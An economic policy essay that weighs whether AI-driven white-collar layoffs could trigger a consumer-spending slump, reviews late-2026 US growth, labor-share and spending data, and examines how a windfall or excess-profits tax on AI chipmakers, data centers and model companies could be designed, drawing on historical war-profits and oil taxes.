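American consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, Associated Press, 2026). At that rate, the largest loss in the table equals about four months of growth, and the smallest equals less than two. Either loss, spread over 18 months, would slow spending growth without reversing it.

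But benefits run out, savings shrink, and someone whose new job pays a quarter of the old one, like the product manager in the note, ends up close to the first row of the table. Savings may also be low to begin with. In February, alongside a forecast of an AI-led consumer crunch much like Shah's, Fortune (2026) reported that Americans were saving only 3.6% of their income. That average doesn't show how much white-collar households have saved.

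Citrini Research's scenario assumes a much larger effect, with a 2% fall in white-collar employment cutting discretionary spending by 3–4%. But by its own 75% figure, the direct loss would be at most 1.5% if the workers laid off had average pay. To reach 3–4%, the people laid off would need to have spent two to nearly three times the group's average, or other people would have to cut back too. The scenario includes some of both, since the layoffs fall on the highest earners and professionals who still have jobs start saving out of fear.

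Fear of layoffs could reduce spending as much as the layoffs themselves. If the other 95% of white-collar workers cut their discretionary spending by 2.4%, the loss would equal the 1.7% in the last row of the table. How much employed professionals save is therefore a better early sign of the loop than the unemployment rate.

### Replies from Citadel Securities and ARK Invest

The fullest economic reply is Frank Flight's essay for Citadel Securities (2026). He treats AI as a productivity shock, which lets companies produce more at lower cost. If measured output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise with it. Under national accounting rules, output therefore cannot surge while total demand collapses.

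Flight is right, and his point refutes the literal version of ghost GDP, but a slump is still possible because the accounts also balance in a recession. If households spend less and nobody else spends more, companies produce less, and output and income fall together. GDP in the note is already shrinking by the first half of 2027, which the accounting allows. Flight accepts this possibility when he writes that a lasting contraction requires labor income to fall with no offsetting rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand. The dispute is over whether those would rise enough to make up for the lost labor income.

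One of them is falling prices. If AI lowers costs and companies compete, everyone's pay buys more. Citrini Research describes many such price cuts but focuses on the sellers' losses. In the scenario, the fee for a homebuyer's agent drops from at least 2.5% of the price to under 1%. On a $500,000 house, that saves somebody at least $7,500 to spend on something else. Citrini comes closest to answering this point in its chapter on mortgages. A displaced worker's monthly payment stays the same when other prices fall, so cheaper goods help the people in most trouble least.

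Flight also expects companies to invest much of what they gain. In February 2026, he put spending on AI infrastructure at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP. He added that about 2,800 data centers were planned in the United States and that construction firms were already hiring for them. Brett Winton of the investment firm ARK Invest made the same point in a March debate with Shah, The Brainstorm's *AI Debate With Citrini Report Co-Author* (2026). According to an unofficial summary of the debate, Winton argued that money saved on wages flows into data centers and the growth of AI companies rather than disappearing.

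The note's own example partly supports him. Its made-up company cuts its wage bill by $30 million and spends $15 million more on AI. Half of the lost wages become revenue for AI suppliers, who pay their own workers and contractors, and the other half becomes profit or lower prices. Shah's answer in the debate, according to the summary, was that the new companies will employ far fewer people for each dollar of revenue. That is a good reply to anyone who expects the old number of jobs to come back, but it is weaker on total spending, which can hold up even when fewer people share the income. Imports help Shah's case, though, because much of the cost of an American data center goes on chips made in Asia, and that money pays wages there.

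To argue that adoption is slow, Flight cites a national survey in which the share of people using AI at work every day had been "unexpectedly stable". New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and he sees no reason for AI to differ just because it can help improve itself. He adds that a rush to automate would drive up the price of computing until human labor became cheaper for some tasks. But in the note, an AI agent at $200 a month does the work of a product manager who earns $180,000 a year, 75 times as much. A company that ran agents all day would pay much more than $200 a month, but the price of computing could still rise a great deal before the manager became cheaper.

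Slow adoption matters more because it gives the economy time to adjust. Retirements and ordinary job changes can absorb a gradual loss of office work, and households can rebuild their savings between shocks. Shah would agree that speed is crucial. ARK's notes on the episode of The Brainstorm list a "timing mismatch" between rising productivity and job losses as one of its key points. Shah and Flight disagree about how fast companies will adopt AI, and the employment figures so far support Flight's view.

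His broadest argument is that people want more as productivity rises. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would bring a fifteen-hour work week by the early twenty-first century. He was roughly right about productivity, but people chose to consume much more and work only a little less, which created new industries and jobs. Citrini Research accepts this history but denies that it will repeat, because AI could do the new jobs too. That depends on what AI will be able to do, which economics can't settle. Even powerful AI wouldn't necessarily cause a slump. Bloch's rival scenario, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, starts from the same premise as the note but ends in prosperity.

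The central bank and the government could still support spending. In the note, cutting interest rates helps the financial system but can't repair the wider economy, because cheap credit doesn't make human intelligence scarce again. That reason is true, but rate cuts raise spending even if nobody gets an old job back, because they lower the cost of new mortgages and encourage building. The Federal Reserve can't cut rates far below zero, though, so in a deep slump the government would have to provide most of the support.

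Flight and Shah are closer on government help than they appear. Flight expects democracies to respond to mass displacement with new fiscal policy, and he lists "no fiscal response" among the conditions for a lasting slump. Shah's tax, with the revenue going to displaced workers, would be such a response, so Flight's optimism depends partly on governments doing something like what Shah asks. Governments could do it quickly without a new tax by borrowing, as the United States did in 2020. The danger to spending is a reason to support people who lose their pay, but taxing AI gains to fund that support needs separate reasons.

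Flight's list also includes "near-total labor substitution", which is too strict a condition. He may be right that permanent collapse would take something close to full automation, but the note describes a bad two-year recession, which would take much less. The slump that began in 2008 eliminated a little over 6% of American jobs.

At the time of the debate, bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave Shah's full scenario a 16% chance. According to the summary of The Brainstorm, Shah considered that too high but thought even a 10% chance would justify serious preparation. Winton replied that 10% unemployment, a 30% fall in share prices and a housing crash don't fit with GDP growth of 10%. But in the note, growth is in single digits during the boom, and the recession comes afterwards.

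### Growth, pay and spending in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This is consistent with the note, in which GDP starts to shrink only around the end of 2026. Without adjusting for inflation, GDP grew at 6.2%, close to the "mid-to-high single-digit" growth that Citrini Research imagined for this period. The BEA's inflation-adjusted measure of total income rose at 4.4%, nearly the same rate as output, so no output is missing from the accounts. Testing the note requires knowing who received the income and what they did with it.

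The third-quarter data do support Flight and Winton on investment. Companies are clearly spending on a large scale, and AI is a major reason. Wiseman reported that in the first official estimate, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, including 37.4% growth in spending on computers and other information equipment. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) of Axios attributed the later upward revision to the AI build-out, software investment and consumer spending.

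There is less sign of the productivity boom that the note describes, in which output per hour rises at rates not seen since the 1950s. Quarterly growth figures imply that the economy was about 2.2% larger in the third quarter than a year earlier, while the number of jobs grew by roughly 0.5%. Output per job therefore rose by a little under 2%, a respectable but ordinary gain. AI spending can raise GDP well before AI replaces many workers, because a data center counts as investment while it is being built.

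The best evidence for ghost GDP is the division of income. Workers' share of income in nonfarm businesses fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947, as Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers*. Corporate profits, meanwhile, rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, according to the BEA.

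AI can't have caused most of this decline, because most of it happened before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Labor's share was 63.9% in early 2000, by Crosby's figures, and a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010.

Labor's share fell by 0.9 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026, compared with an average fall of about 0.4 points a year since 2000. In the note's fictional scenario, labor's share of GDP falls by ten points in four years, or about 0.6 points a quarter, so the actual drop was faster for that one quarter. One quarter is weak evidence, because profits are volatile and officials revise the figures, but several more like it would be hard to dismiss.

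Consumer spending does not fit the idea of ghost GDP. After inflation, it grew at a 3.8% annual rate in both the second and third quarters, according to TD Bank's *U.S. Consumer Spending Cools in September as Inflation Bites* (2026). Households evidently bought more even as labor's share fell. Employees can receive a smaller share of a growing total and still have more to spend, and owners were spending too.

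But growth in spending had almost stopped by autumn. After inflation, spending rose by 0.1% in September and was flat in October, according to the BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). The saving rate rose from 3.6% to 4.1% in October, as one would expect if employed people had begun to worry about their jobs. But income after tax and inflation also rose by 0.5% that month, so much of the extra saving may be money people had not yet spent.

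Other explanations fit October's slower spending at least as well. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. shoppers slowed spending in October* (2026) attributed the caution to high prices and economic uncertainty, and TD Bank had already warned that energy prices and borrowing costs would hold spending back. Consumer prices were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, and Brown thought that strong growth might give the Federal Reserve more room to raise interest rates. Rising prices and talk of higher rates point to a different problem from the one Shah describes. In the note, long-term interest rates start to fall around this time because bond investors expect weak consumption. Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) reports forecasts, based on early data, of 2.9% growth in the fourth quarter, which is slower than before but far from a recession.

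Spending growth also varied widely between households. Fortune (2026) reported Zandi's estimate that the top fifth, those with incomes of $200,000 or more, spent 4% more after inflation in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the bottom 80% spent no more than the year before. This doesn't fit the theory well, because many of the big spenders hold the jobs that AI is supposed to threaten. But it does support the note's claim that the economy depends heavily on a minority of consumers.

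The page for Shah's later interview with Hidden Forces refers to a "synthetic short on the US consumer economy" hidden in AI investments, meaning that a bet on AI companies is also a bet against ordinary shoppers. In 2026, however, AI shares and consumer spending have mostly risen together. High share prices have made well-off households richer, and those households have kept spending. If AI shares fell sharply, consumer spending could drop even if AI displaced no one, and the gains Shah wants to tax would shrink too.

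## What a windfall is and how a tax can measure it

Shah proposed taxing incremental or windfall gains without saying which he meant. A tax on incremental gains would depend on how much a company's profit has grown, and a tax on windfall gains would depend on whether its investors expected the growth, so the two taxes would fall on different companies.

In *Excess Profit Taxes*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022) split a company's profit into a normal return and economic rent. The normal return is the profit just sufficient to make an investment worthwhile, equal to what a safe bond would have paid plus compensation for risk. Everything above it is economic rent, which can come from market power or from control of something scarce, such as a cheap oil field. Windfalls are rents that come from unforeseen events such as wars or pandemics,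 but much rent is predictable, such as what a company earns every year from an old monopoly.

An incremental gain may not be rent. If an airline loses money one year and makes a small profit the next, its profit has grown, but its owners may still be earning less than they would on government bonds.

### Two ways to calculate the tax

Tax officials can't observe what investors expected, so in practice governments use one of two substitutes:

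Tax on the incremental gain = *t* × (this year's profit − average profit in earlier years)

Tax on rent = *t* × (this year's profit − *r* × capital)

Here *t* is the tax rate and *r* is the normal return, which the law sets as a fixed percentage. A company owes nothing if the figure in brackets is negative. Governments that want to tax only the windfall usually use past profit as the baseline, and a return on capital suits those that want to tax high profits in general.

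An invented firm has capital of 200, and its profit rises from 10 to 50. The tax rate is 25% and the normal return is 10%. Under an incremental tax, the firm's gain is 50 − 10 = 40, so it owes 10. Under a tax on rent, the normal return is 10% of 200, or 20, which leaves rent of 30 and a bill of 7.5. The firm therefore pays a third more under the incremental tax. The gap equals the tax rate times the difference between the normal return and the firm's earlier profit, so the two bills are equal only if the firm was earning exactly the normal return before the boom.

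For firms with other histories, the gap can be much wider.

| Profit of a firm with capital of 200 | Tax on the incremental gain | Tax on rent |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 10 to 50 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Rises from 30 to 50 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Stays at 50, as in earlier years | 0 | 7.5 |
| Recovers from 10 to 20 | 2.5 | 0 |

In real data, the tax on rent has the larger base. Hebous and colleagues used both methods to measure the excess profits of about 3,000 large listed companies in 2020. Counting profit above a 10% return on shareholders' money gave a total more than twice as large as counting profit above the average of earlier years. Many big companies had been earning well over 10% before the pandemic, like the firm in the third row.

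Lawmakers have to choose a number for each formula. For the tax on rent, it is the normal return, which American law set at 8% of capital during the First World War. The invented firm's rent is 40 if the normal return is 5%, and 20 if it is 15%. For the incremental tax, lawmakers have to choose the baseline period, which is harder. If each year's profit is compared with the average of the previous four years and the firm's profit stays at 50, its tax falls from 10 to 7.5, 5, 2.5 and then zero in the fifth year. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it becomes more outdated every year and makes no sense for a company that didn't exist during the baseline period.

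Capital is also hard to measure in this industry. Accounting rules treat most research spending as a cost in the year it occurs, so a model that was expensive to develop may hardly appear among its owner's assets. Suppose the invented firm had spent another 200 on research that did not appear on its balance sheet. Its true capital would be 400, its normal return 40 and its rent 10, so the correct tax would be 2.5 instead of 7.5. Errors can also favor the company, because overstated assets reduce the tax.

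### A chipmaker, a model company and a bank

Suppose a chipmaker designed a processor in 2021 for a modest market, and demand soared after the release of ChatGPT. Most of the extra profit on that processor is a windfall. Profit on a processor it began designing in 2024 appears in the same accounts but is different, because by then the company was hiring engineers and reserving factory space in expectation of high prices.

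Congress faced the same problem with oil in 1980. It taxed oil from existing wells heavily and newly discovered oil lightly, because producers had drilled the old wells without expecting high prices. Old and new investments are harder to separate for chips, because chip designs build on one another for decades and have no equivalent of a drilling date. Four years into the AI boom, a chipmaker's current profit may include a lot of rent, but little of it can still be unexpected.

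A model company that lost money for years in the hope of large profits has no windfall when the profits come, because its investors paid for that chance. It may well have rent, but the calculation has to count the earlier losses. Suppose such a company loses 20 a year for four years and then earns 50 a year. The incremental formula treats at least the full 50 from the first profitable year as a gain. A well-designed tax on rent lets the company carry its losses forward with interest at the normal return. At 10%, the losses grow to about 102 by the first profitable year, so the company pays no tax for two years and starts paying in the third, on about 42.

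The hardest case is a bank that earns more because it replaced staff with AI. The bank planned the change and may have spent heavily on it, so the gain is hardly a windfall. Part of the gain is a normal return on the new software, and the rest is rent that lasts until rival banks do the same and compete it away. Yet the gain is clearly incremental, and it is the one most directly connected to the lost jobs that worry Shah.

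A tax on AI gains would also require proof that AI caused them. The model company could show this easily. The chipmaker could sort its sales by customer, though some of its processors are also used in game consoles or for weather forecasting. The bank would have to estimate what it would have earned without AI, in a year when interest rates and loan losses changed too. If AI saved it $300 million on wages and higher interest rates brought in another $500 million, its accounts would show only the total.

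Companies normally calculate their own tax and the authorities then check it, so the bank would make the first estimate of its AI savings and would have an incentive to make it low. Companies now have an incentive to credit AI for their layoffs, but a tax on AI savings would reverse it. A tax office trying to prove the bank wrong would know much less about the bank's operations than the bank does.

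Governments in the First World War similarly set out to tax profits that the war had caused. Hebous and colleagues quote the economist Carl Plehn, who wrote in 1920 that in the end "all profits were drawn into the net", because nobody could separate war profits from the rest. An AI tax would probably also end up covering all profits. A general tax on rent would not require proof that AI caused the profit, but it would also fall on companies whose profits are unrelated to AI.

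### Four windfall taxes in practice

The table describes four such taxes and, where possible, the bill for the invented firm whose profit rises from 10 to 50.

| Tax | Baseline | Rate | Bill for the invented firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US war-profits tax, 1918 | Average profit in 1911–1913, adjusted for new capital | 80% | 32 |
| US Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, 1980 | A fixed price per barrel, raised with inflation | 22.5% to 70% | Depends on the oil price, not on profit |
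| UK Energy Profits Levy, 2022 | None | 25%, later 38% | 19 at the later rate, before allowances |
| EU solidarity contribution, 2022 | 120% of average profit in 2018–2021 | At least 33% | 12.5 |

The wartime taxes are the best case for the idea. In 1918, a company in the United States calculated a war-profits tax and an excess-profits tax, and paid the larger. The excess-profits tax applied to profits above $3,000 plus 8% of capital. When Congress revived the system in 1940, it let companies use the method that gave them the smaller bill. Rates ranged from 30% to 95%, and the tax brought in about 22% of federal revenue in 1943.

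Britain taxed profits above a pre-war standard at 80% in 1918 and got almost a third of its revenue from the tax. Hebous and colleagues cite figures showing that British companies' average pre-tax return on equity rose from 10.1% before the war to 25.8% in 1915–1918. The after-tax return rose from 9.8% to 14.8%, so shareholders kept about a third of the increase. These taxes worked in economies where the state was a leading customer and factory owners couldn't easily move their profits abroad. Hebous and colleagues consider the main difference today to be profit shifting, in which multinationals report their profits in low-tax countries.

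The American oil tax of 1980 was much less successful. Congress passed it in exchange for ending controls on domestic oil prices, because decontrol would otherwise have given producers a large gain on wells they already owned. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, it was really an excise tax, a charge on each barrel sold. For most oil from existing wells, a major company paid 70% of the difference between the selling price and a base price of $12.81. At 1980's average world price of $32.37, that came to about $13.70 a barrel before adjustments. The cost of producing a barrel didn't affect the tax unless the tax exceeded 90% of the profit on that barrel.

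Officials forecast that the windfall tax on oil would raise $393 billion by 1990, but it raised $80 billion. Producers could deduct it when calculating their income tax, which reduced the government's net gain to about $38 billion. The forecast had assumed that oil prices would keep rising. By 1988 the average price had fallen to $13.25, below a base price that inflation had pushed up to $19.54. In fiscal year 1987, the tax raised $15 million instead of the expected $52.5 billion, and Congress repealed it the year after.

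The tax also reduced American oil production. The Congressional Research Service estimates that it cut domestic output by between 1.2% and 4.8% from 1980 to 1986, with the range based on assumptions about how strongly producers react to prices. The tax was also very hard to administer, because it covered about a million producers and several categories of oil. A tax on each AI chip or unit of computing could likewise discourage production at the margin, because it would ignore costs.

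Britain's Energy Profits Levy is a windfall tax mostly in name, since it applies to all of a company's profit from producing oil and gas, with no threshold. The government announced it in May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices. It started at 25%, on top of a permanent 40% rate. The levy was due to end in December 2025, but the government extended it three times, to March 2030, and raised the rate to 35% and then 38%, according to *Oil and gas revenues* (2025) by the OBR, the official budget forecaster.

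The government expected the levy to raise an extra £5 billion in its first 12 months. It raised £2.6 billion in the financial year to March 2023 and £3.6 billion in the next, according to HMRC's *Statistics of government revenues from UK oil and gas production September 2024* (2024). The periods don't match exactly, since the levy began almost two months into the first financial year, but receipts fell short of £5 billion even in the first full year, when the rate was higher than the estimate had assumed. Receipts fell to £2.9 billion in 2024–25, according to HMRC's *Government revenues from oil and gas production September 2025* (2025), and to about £2.5 billion in the year to March 2026, according to the accountancy firm RSM UK's *Higher oil price drives hike in fuel duty revenues* (2026).

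Total oil and gas revenue in the levy's first two years, however, beat most of the OBR's forecasts, because prices were higher than it had assumed. The exception was its November 2022 forecast, which assumed very high gas prices and proved too optimistic. Like the American experience, this suggests that revenue from a windfall tax is about as predictable as the boom it taxes. Shah's plan needs money when unemployment is highest, and AI profits may not peak in the same year.

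Oil companies responded partly through tax planning. The OBR describes profitable companies merging with ones that had large unused tax losses, which let them set those losses against their profits. Some producers also left the North Sea or sold assets there, and many of them blamed the levy, according to RSM UK's *UK oil and gas revenues slide as North Sea operators withdraw* (2025). A business lobby's statement, Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce's *North Sea tax revenues plummet as windfall levy backfires* (2025), cites an industry warning of almost 1,000 job losses a month.

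Those who pay a tax can be expected to blame it, and North Sea production was declining long before 2022. According to LSE's *Institute responds to potential premature removal of Energy Profits Levy*, oil producers in Norway face the same total rate of 78%. But Norway has had its special petroleum tax since 1975 and refunds part of the cost of unsuccessful exploration. British producers have had to plan around a rate and an expiry date that kept changing, which probably did at least as much harm as the rate itself.

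The British government has since tried to make the next windfall tax predictable. In 2030, or earlier if prices fall far enough, draft legislation would replace the levy with a 35% charge on oil and gas revenue above set thresholds (HMRC, 2026). Companies would know the rule years in advance, so they could allow for it when they invest. But the charge falls on revenue, as the American one did, so a producer with high costs would pay it even with little profit.

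The EU's solidarity contribution is the purest incremental tax of the four. It covered oil, gas, coal and refining companies, and governments could apply it to profits from 2022, 2023 or both. EU ministers adopted it in October 2022, when companies had already earned most of that year's profit and could no longer reduce the investment behind it. ExxonMobil challenged it in court within three months.

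### The effect on investment

In theory, a tax on true rent avoids the main objection to taxing AI gains, which is that companies will then invest less in AI. Suppose shareholders need a 10% return and a data center would earn 12%. A 25% tax on rent takes a quarter of the two points above that 10% and leaves 11.5%, so the project still goes ahead. An ordinary 25% tax on the whole profit leaves only 9%, so the shareholders refuse. To leave them 10% after that tax, a project must earn *r*/(1 − *t*), or 13.3%, where *r* is the return they need and *t* is the tax rate. Hebous and colleagues conclude that governments can tax rent at a much higher rate than ordinary profit without distorting investment.

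The theory assumes that the tax treats losses the same way as gains. A start-up might cost 100 and have a one-in-five chance of paying out 600 a year later, and otherwise pay nothing. The average payout is 120, and investors who want a 10% return need 110. A 50% tax on any payout above 110 would leave a winner with 355 and reduce the average payout to 71, so nobody would invest. If the government also refunded half of each loser's shortfall from 110, the average would be 115 and the start-up would still be worth funding.

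Carrying losses forward can't replace the refund for a failed company, which will never have profits to set them against. Few governments would want to send money to the backers of failed AI companies. But without refunds, a tax on only the winners' profits takes part of the reward that persuaded people to take the risk. This is a serious problem for model companies, where one success may have to pay for many failures.

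A tax on a windfall doesn't need such careful design, since it can't discourage investments that have already been made. But a government can surprise investors only once or twice. After three extensions of a temporary levy, British oil companies have good reason to expect another. A tax on AI would no longer be a surprise either, because Shah made his proposal publicly in February 2026 and anyone who has invested since then could take the risk of a tax into account. So a tax on AI profits from 2027 onward can't be a windfall tax in the strict sense, and its effect on investment will depend on how well it separates rent from the normal return.

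Share prices also make it hard to tax whoever received the windfall. When investors realize that a company will earn large profits, its shares rise at once, so the windfall goes to whoever owns them that day. Someone who buys later pays for the expected profits and may earn only a normal return. An unexpected tax on those profits falls on the later buyer, while the early owner may already have sold. A Tax Foundation article in Fortune (2026) notes that the rise in AI shares does not yet reflect taxable profits, but that owners who sell could owe capital gains tax. That existing tax reaches the early owner better than a new tax on company profits would.

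A temporary tax can encourage too much investment. Hebous and colleagues give the example of a project that costs 100 and whose later returns are worth 90 today. If a company can deduct the whole cost from a 20% tax that will soon expire, it saves 20 now and pays no such tax on the returns, so a project that would have lost 10 gains the company 10. Only companies that already have excess profits get this benefit, so it favors established firms over start-ups. A short AI windfall tax with generous deductions might therefore speed up the construction of data centers.

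Shah answers the objection in an essay that his critic annode quotes, arguing that raising the rate somewhat "will not meaningfully deter corporate investment" because companies have so much to gain from AI. He is right about the most promising projects, since a data center that should earn 40% a year still earns 30% after a 25% tax. But companies with a huge opportunity keep investing until the next project would barely earn the normal return, and a higher tax on all profit rules out that last project, however many better ones came before it.

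His reply is stronger if a shortage of chips or electricity stops AI companies before they get that far, because every project they can build then earns well above the normal return. Much of their profit is then rent, and taxing it would do little harm. The size of the opportunity is therefore a better argument for a tax on rent than for the higher general rate that Shah was defending.

annode calls the reply wishful thinking, because companies can move. This is a separate objection. A very profitable project might go ahead despite the tax, but in another country, and Shah himself concedes that his plan needs more international tax coordination. An oil field has to stay where it is, which is one reason governments have found oil rents easier to tax. In a later policy brief, Hebous, in *Has the Time Come for Excess Profit Taxes?*, suggests that countries jointly tax multinationals' excess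 profits and divide the base according to where the companies make their sales. Moving a headquarters would then achieve little, since the customers would stay where they are.

### The Windfall Clause

Six years before Shah's interview, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed a version of the idea that required no tax law. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), they suggested that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extremely large. The share owed would rise as a company's profits grew relative to the world's total output, as in a progressive income tax. The heavier obligations would start when profits reached 1% of that output in a single year. In 2020 that would have been roughly $860 billion, about a ninth of what the world's 40,000 largest companies earned combined.

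The high threshold partly answers the objection about investment. Hardly any investors decide whether to fund an AI company based on what happens after its first trillion dollars of profit. A company that signs early also promises profits it will probably never earn, so it gives up little by signing. The clause depends only on the size of the profit, so nobody has to prove what AI caused.

It has an obvious weakness, which its supporters discussed from the start. A company that signs must offer investors slightly less than a rival that doesn't, so money may flow to the companies least willing to share. A tax avoids this problem within one country because every company has to pay it. The threshold is also far too high for Shah's purpose. Millions of office workers could lose their jobs while the gains were spread over dozens of companies, none of them earning close to 1% of world output.

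Valenti writes in *The Intelligence Dividend*, a 2026 proposal, that the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf". He wants to revive it and add a fee, which could start now, of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centers use. The fee would bring in money before any company became extremely rich, but it would be based on electricity use, so unprofitable data centers would pay it at the same rate. Yelizarova has the same underlying aim, and in *The Missing Institution* she argues for a global dividend in case AI wealth ends up in few hands.

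## How much could be taxed at chipmakers, data centers and model companies

By the autumn of 2026 chipmakers were earning most of the profit from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money, and data center profits are hard to separate from those of their owners' other businesses. This fits what Shah said on TBPN in February, when he was certain that semiconductor companies would win and much less sure about model companies. But more than two-thirds of the profit at the four big chip companies goes to firms in South Korea and Taiwan, and the US government mostly cannot tax it.

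### Chipmakers

Nvidia designs the processors that train and run most AI models. It earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93% of that revenue came from data centers. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the processors. Samsung and SK Hynix, in South Korea, make memory chips that AI processors need to work quickly.

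The memory makers' profits have grown fastest. Samsung's operating profit (profit before interest and tax) was almost nine times as high as a year earlier, and Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) attributes nearly all of it to chips. Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026) puts SK hynix's operating profit at 83.3 trillion won, about 80% of its revenue. 박's *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026) puts TSMC's margin at 58.7%.

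The table converts the latest quarter's results to billions of dollars, and uses the same exchange rates for the year before.

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit | Net profit | Net profit a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 115.8 | 77.5 | 65.3 | 31.9 |
| Samsung | 146.2 | 80.4 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
| SK Hynix | 78.3 | 62.4 | 29.8 | 9.4 |
| TSMC | 46.7 | 27.4 | 23.9 | 14.1 |

Samsung made a larger operating profit than Nvidia, and Nvidia accounts for only 31% of the total for the four companies.

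SK Hynix's profit is probably the closest to a true windfall in the industry. Its revenue more than quadrupled in a year, and a company can't build memory factories that fast, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices and a shift to more expensive products. How much a tax would raise from SK Hynix depends heavily on whether it applies to net or operating profit. Net profit was less than half of operating profit, and Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand* reports that it had fallen 58% since the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter net profit of about 95 trillion won, more than the company's operating profit in any quarter, so something other than chip sales must have inflated it. Operating profit is therefore the steadier base for a tax on chipmakers.

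### Data centers

The largest data center owners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also earn large profits from online shopping, office software and advertising. An AI model and a retailer's inventory records can run in the same building, so the profit on AI depends largely on how the owner divides shared costs.

These companies' equipment purchases also reduce their taxable profit. The biggest cloud companies spent $60.1 billion on Nvidia's data center products in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Since 2025, American law has let companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the first year. A cloud company can therefore use its AI spending to cut the tax on its advertising profits. If its taxable profit falls as a result, it might owe nothing under a tax on incremental gains.

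Nvidia sold another $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds and to industrial and other business customers, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The smaller clouds include specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power and have no advertising business to support them. They typically borrow to buy chips that lose their value within a few years.

Suppose such an operator buys servers for 100, borrows 80 of that at 10% interest, and writes the servers off over five years. It earns 35 a year in rent and spends 9 on electricity and staff. Subtracting 20 for depreciation leaves an operating profit of 6, but the interest is 8, so the operator loses 2. An ordinary profits tax would collect nothing, but a tax on operating profit, the better base for SK Hynix, would apply to the 6 despite the loss.

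Some operators are probably doing much better than this. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic says in its filing that this computing costs "significantly more" than computing under its long-term deals. Operators with spare capacity to rent out that quarter earned a premium, but the premium will last only until the shortage ends.

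### Model companies

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but its operating expenses were $17.5 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it had an operating loss of $567 million. Without stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' charitable donations, it would have made a profit of about $2.5 billion for the quarter, a 15% margin. A 25% tax on profit at that quarterly rate would raise only about $2.5 billion a year.

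OpenAI is much further from making a profit. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. Neither company had an operating profit to tax, though their revenues aren't strictly comparable because they count sales through partners differently.

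Investors nevertheless value such companies very highly, because share prices reflect expected future profits. Suppose a company will earn nothing for five years and then 100 a year forever, and its investors want a 10% return. It will be worth 1,000 at the end of the fifth year, so it is worth 1,000/1.1⁵, or about 620, today. A tax on profits would collect nothing from it for five years. Losses during those years would delay the tax further, since American law lets a company set old losses against up to 80% of its later profits.

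A rising valuation can even lower a company's reported profit. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, which Nolan attributes mostly to an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes had become more valuable, and the company had to record the increase as a cost.

Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Unless its revenue grows enormously, much of it will pass through to chipmakers and data centers. A government that wanted a share of the model companies' value now would have to take stock instead of cash.

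### A budget for 4 million displaced workers

Nvidia is the only one of the four chip companies that the United States could easily tax in full, so it is the natural case for a rough estimate. The figures here are illustrative:

- The tax is 25% of Nvidia's net profit above its level a year earlier, on top of existing taxes. NVIDIA's own results give that earlier level as $31.9 billion a quarter.
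- Nvidia earns as much in every quarter of the year as it did in the latest one, and the tax doesn't change how it does business.
- Employers displace 4 million white-collar workers, as in Shah's scenario, who used to earn an average of $80,000. The average is a guess.
- All 4 million stay out of work for a full year, and the government replaces half of their former pay with no help from existing benefits.

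The increase in profit is $33.4 billion a quarter, so a 25% tax on it would raise $33.4 billion a year. Paying displaced workers half their former pay would cost $40,000 each, or $160 billion in all, and the tax would cover about a fifth of that. If the government divided the revenue equally, each worker would get about $8,350.

The following table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Revenue per year | Cost per year | Share covered |
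|---|---|---|---|
| None | $33 billion | $160 billion | 21% |
| The tax rate is 50% | $67 billion | $160 billion | 42% |
| The baseline is $10 billion a year, more than Nvidia ever earned before the AI boom | $63 billion | $160 billion | 39% |
| Former pay averages $120,000 | $33 billion | $240 billion | 14% |
| Only 2 million people need support | $33 billion | $80 billion | 42% |
| Nvidia's profit falls by a quarter | $17 billion | $160 billion | 11% |
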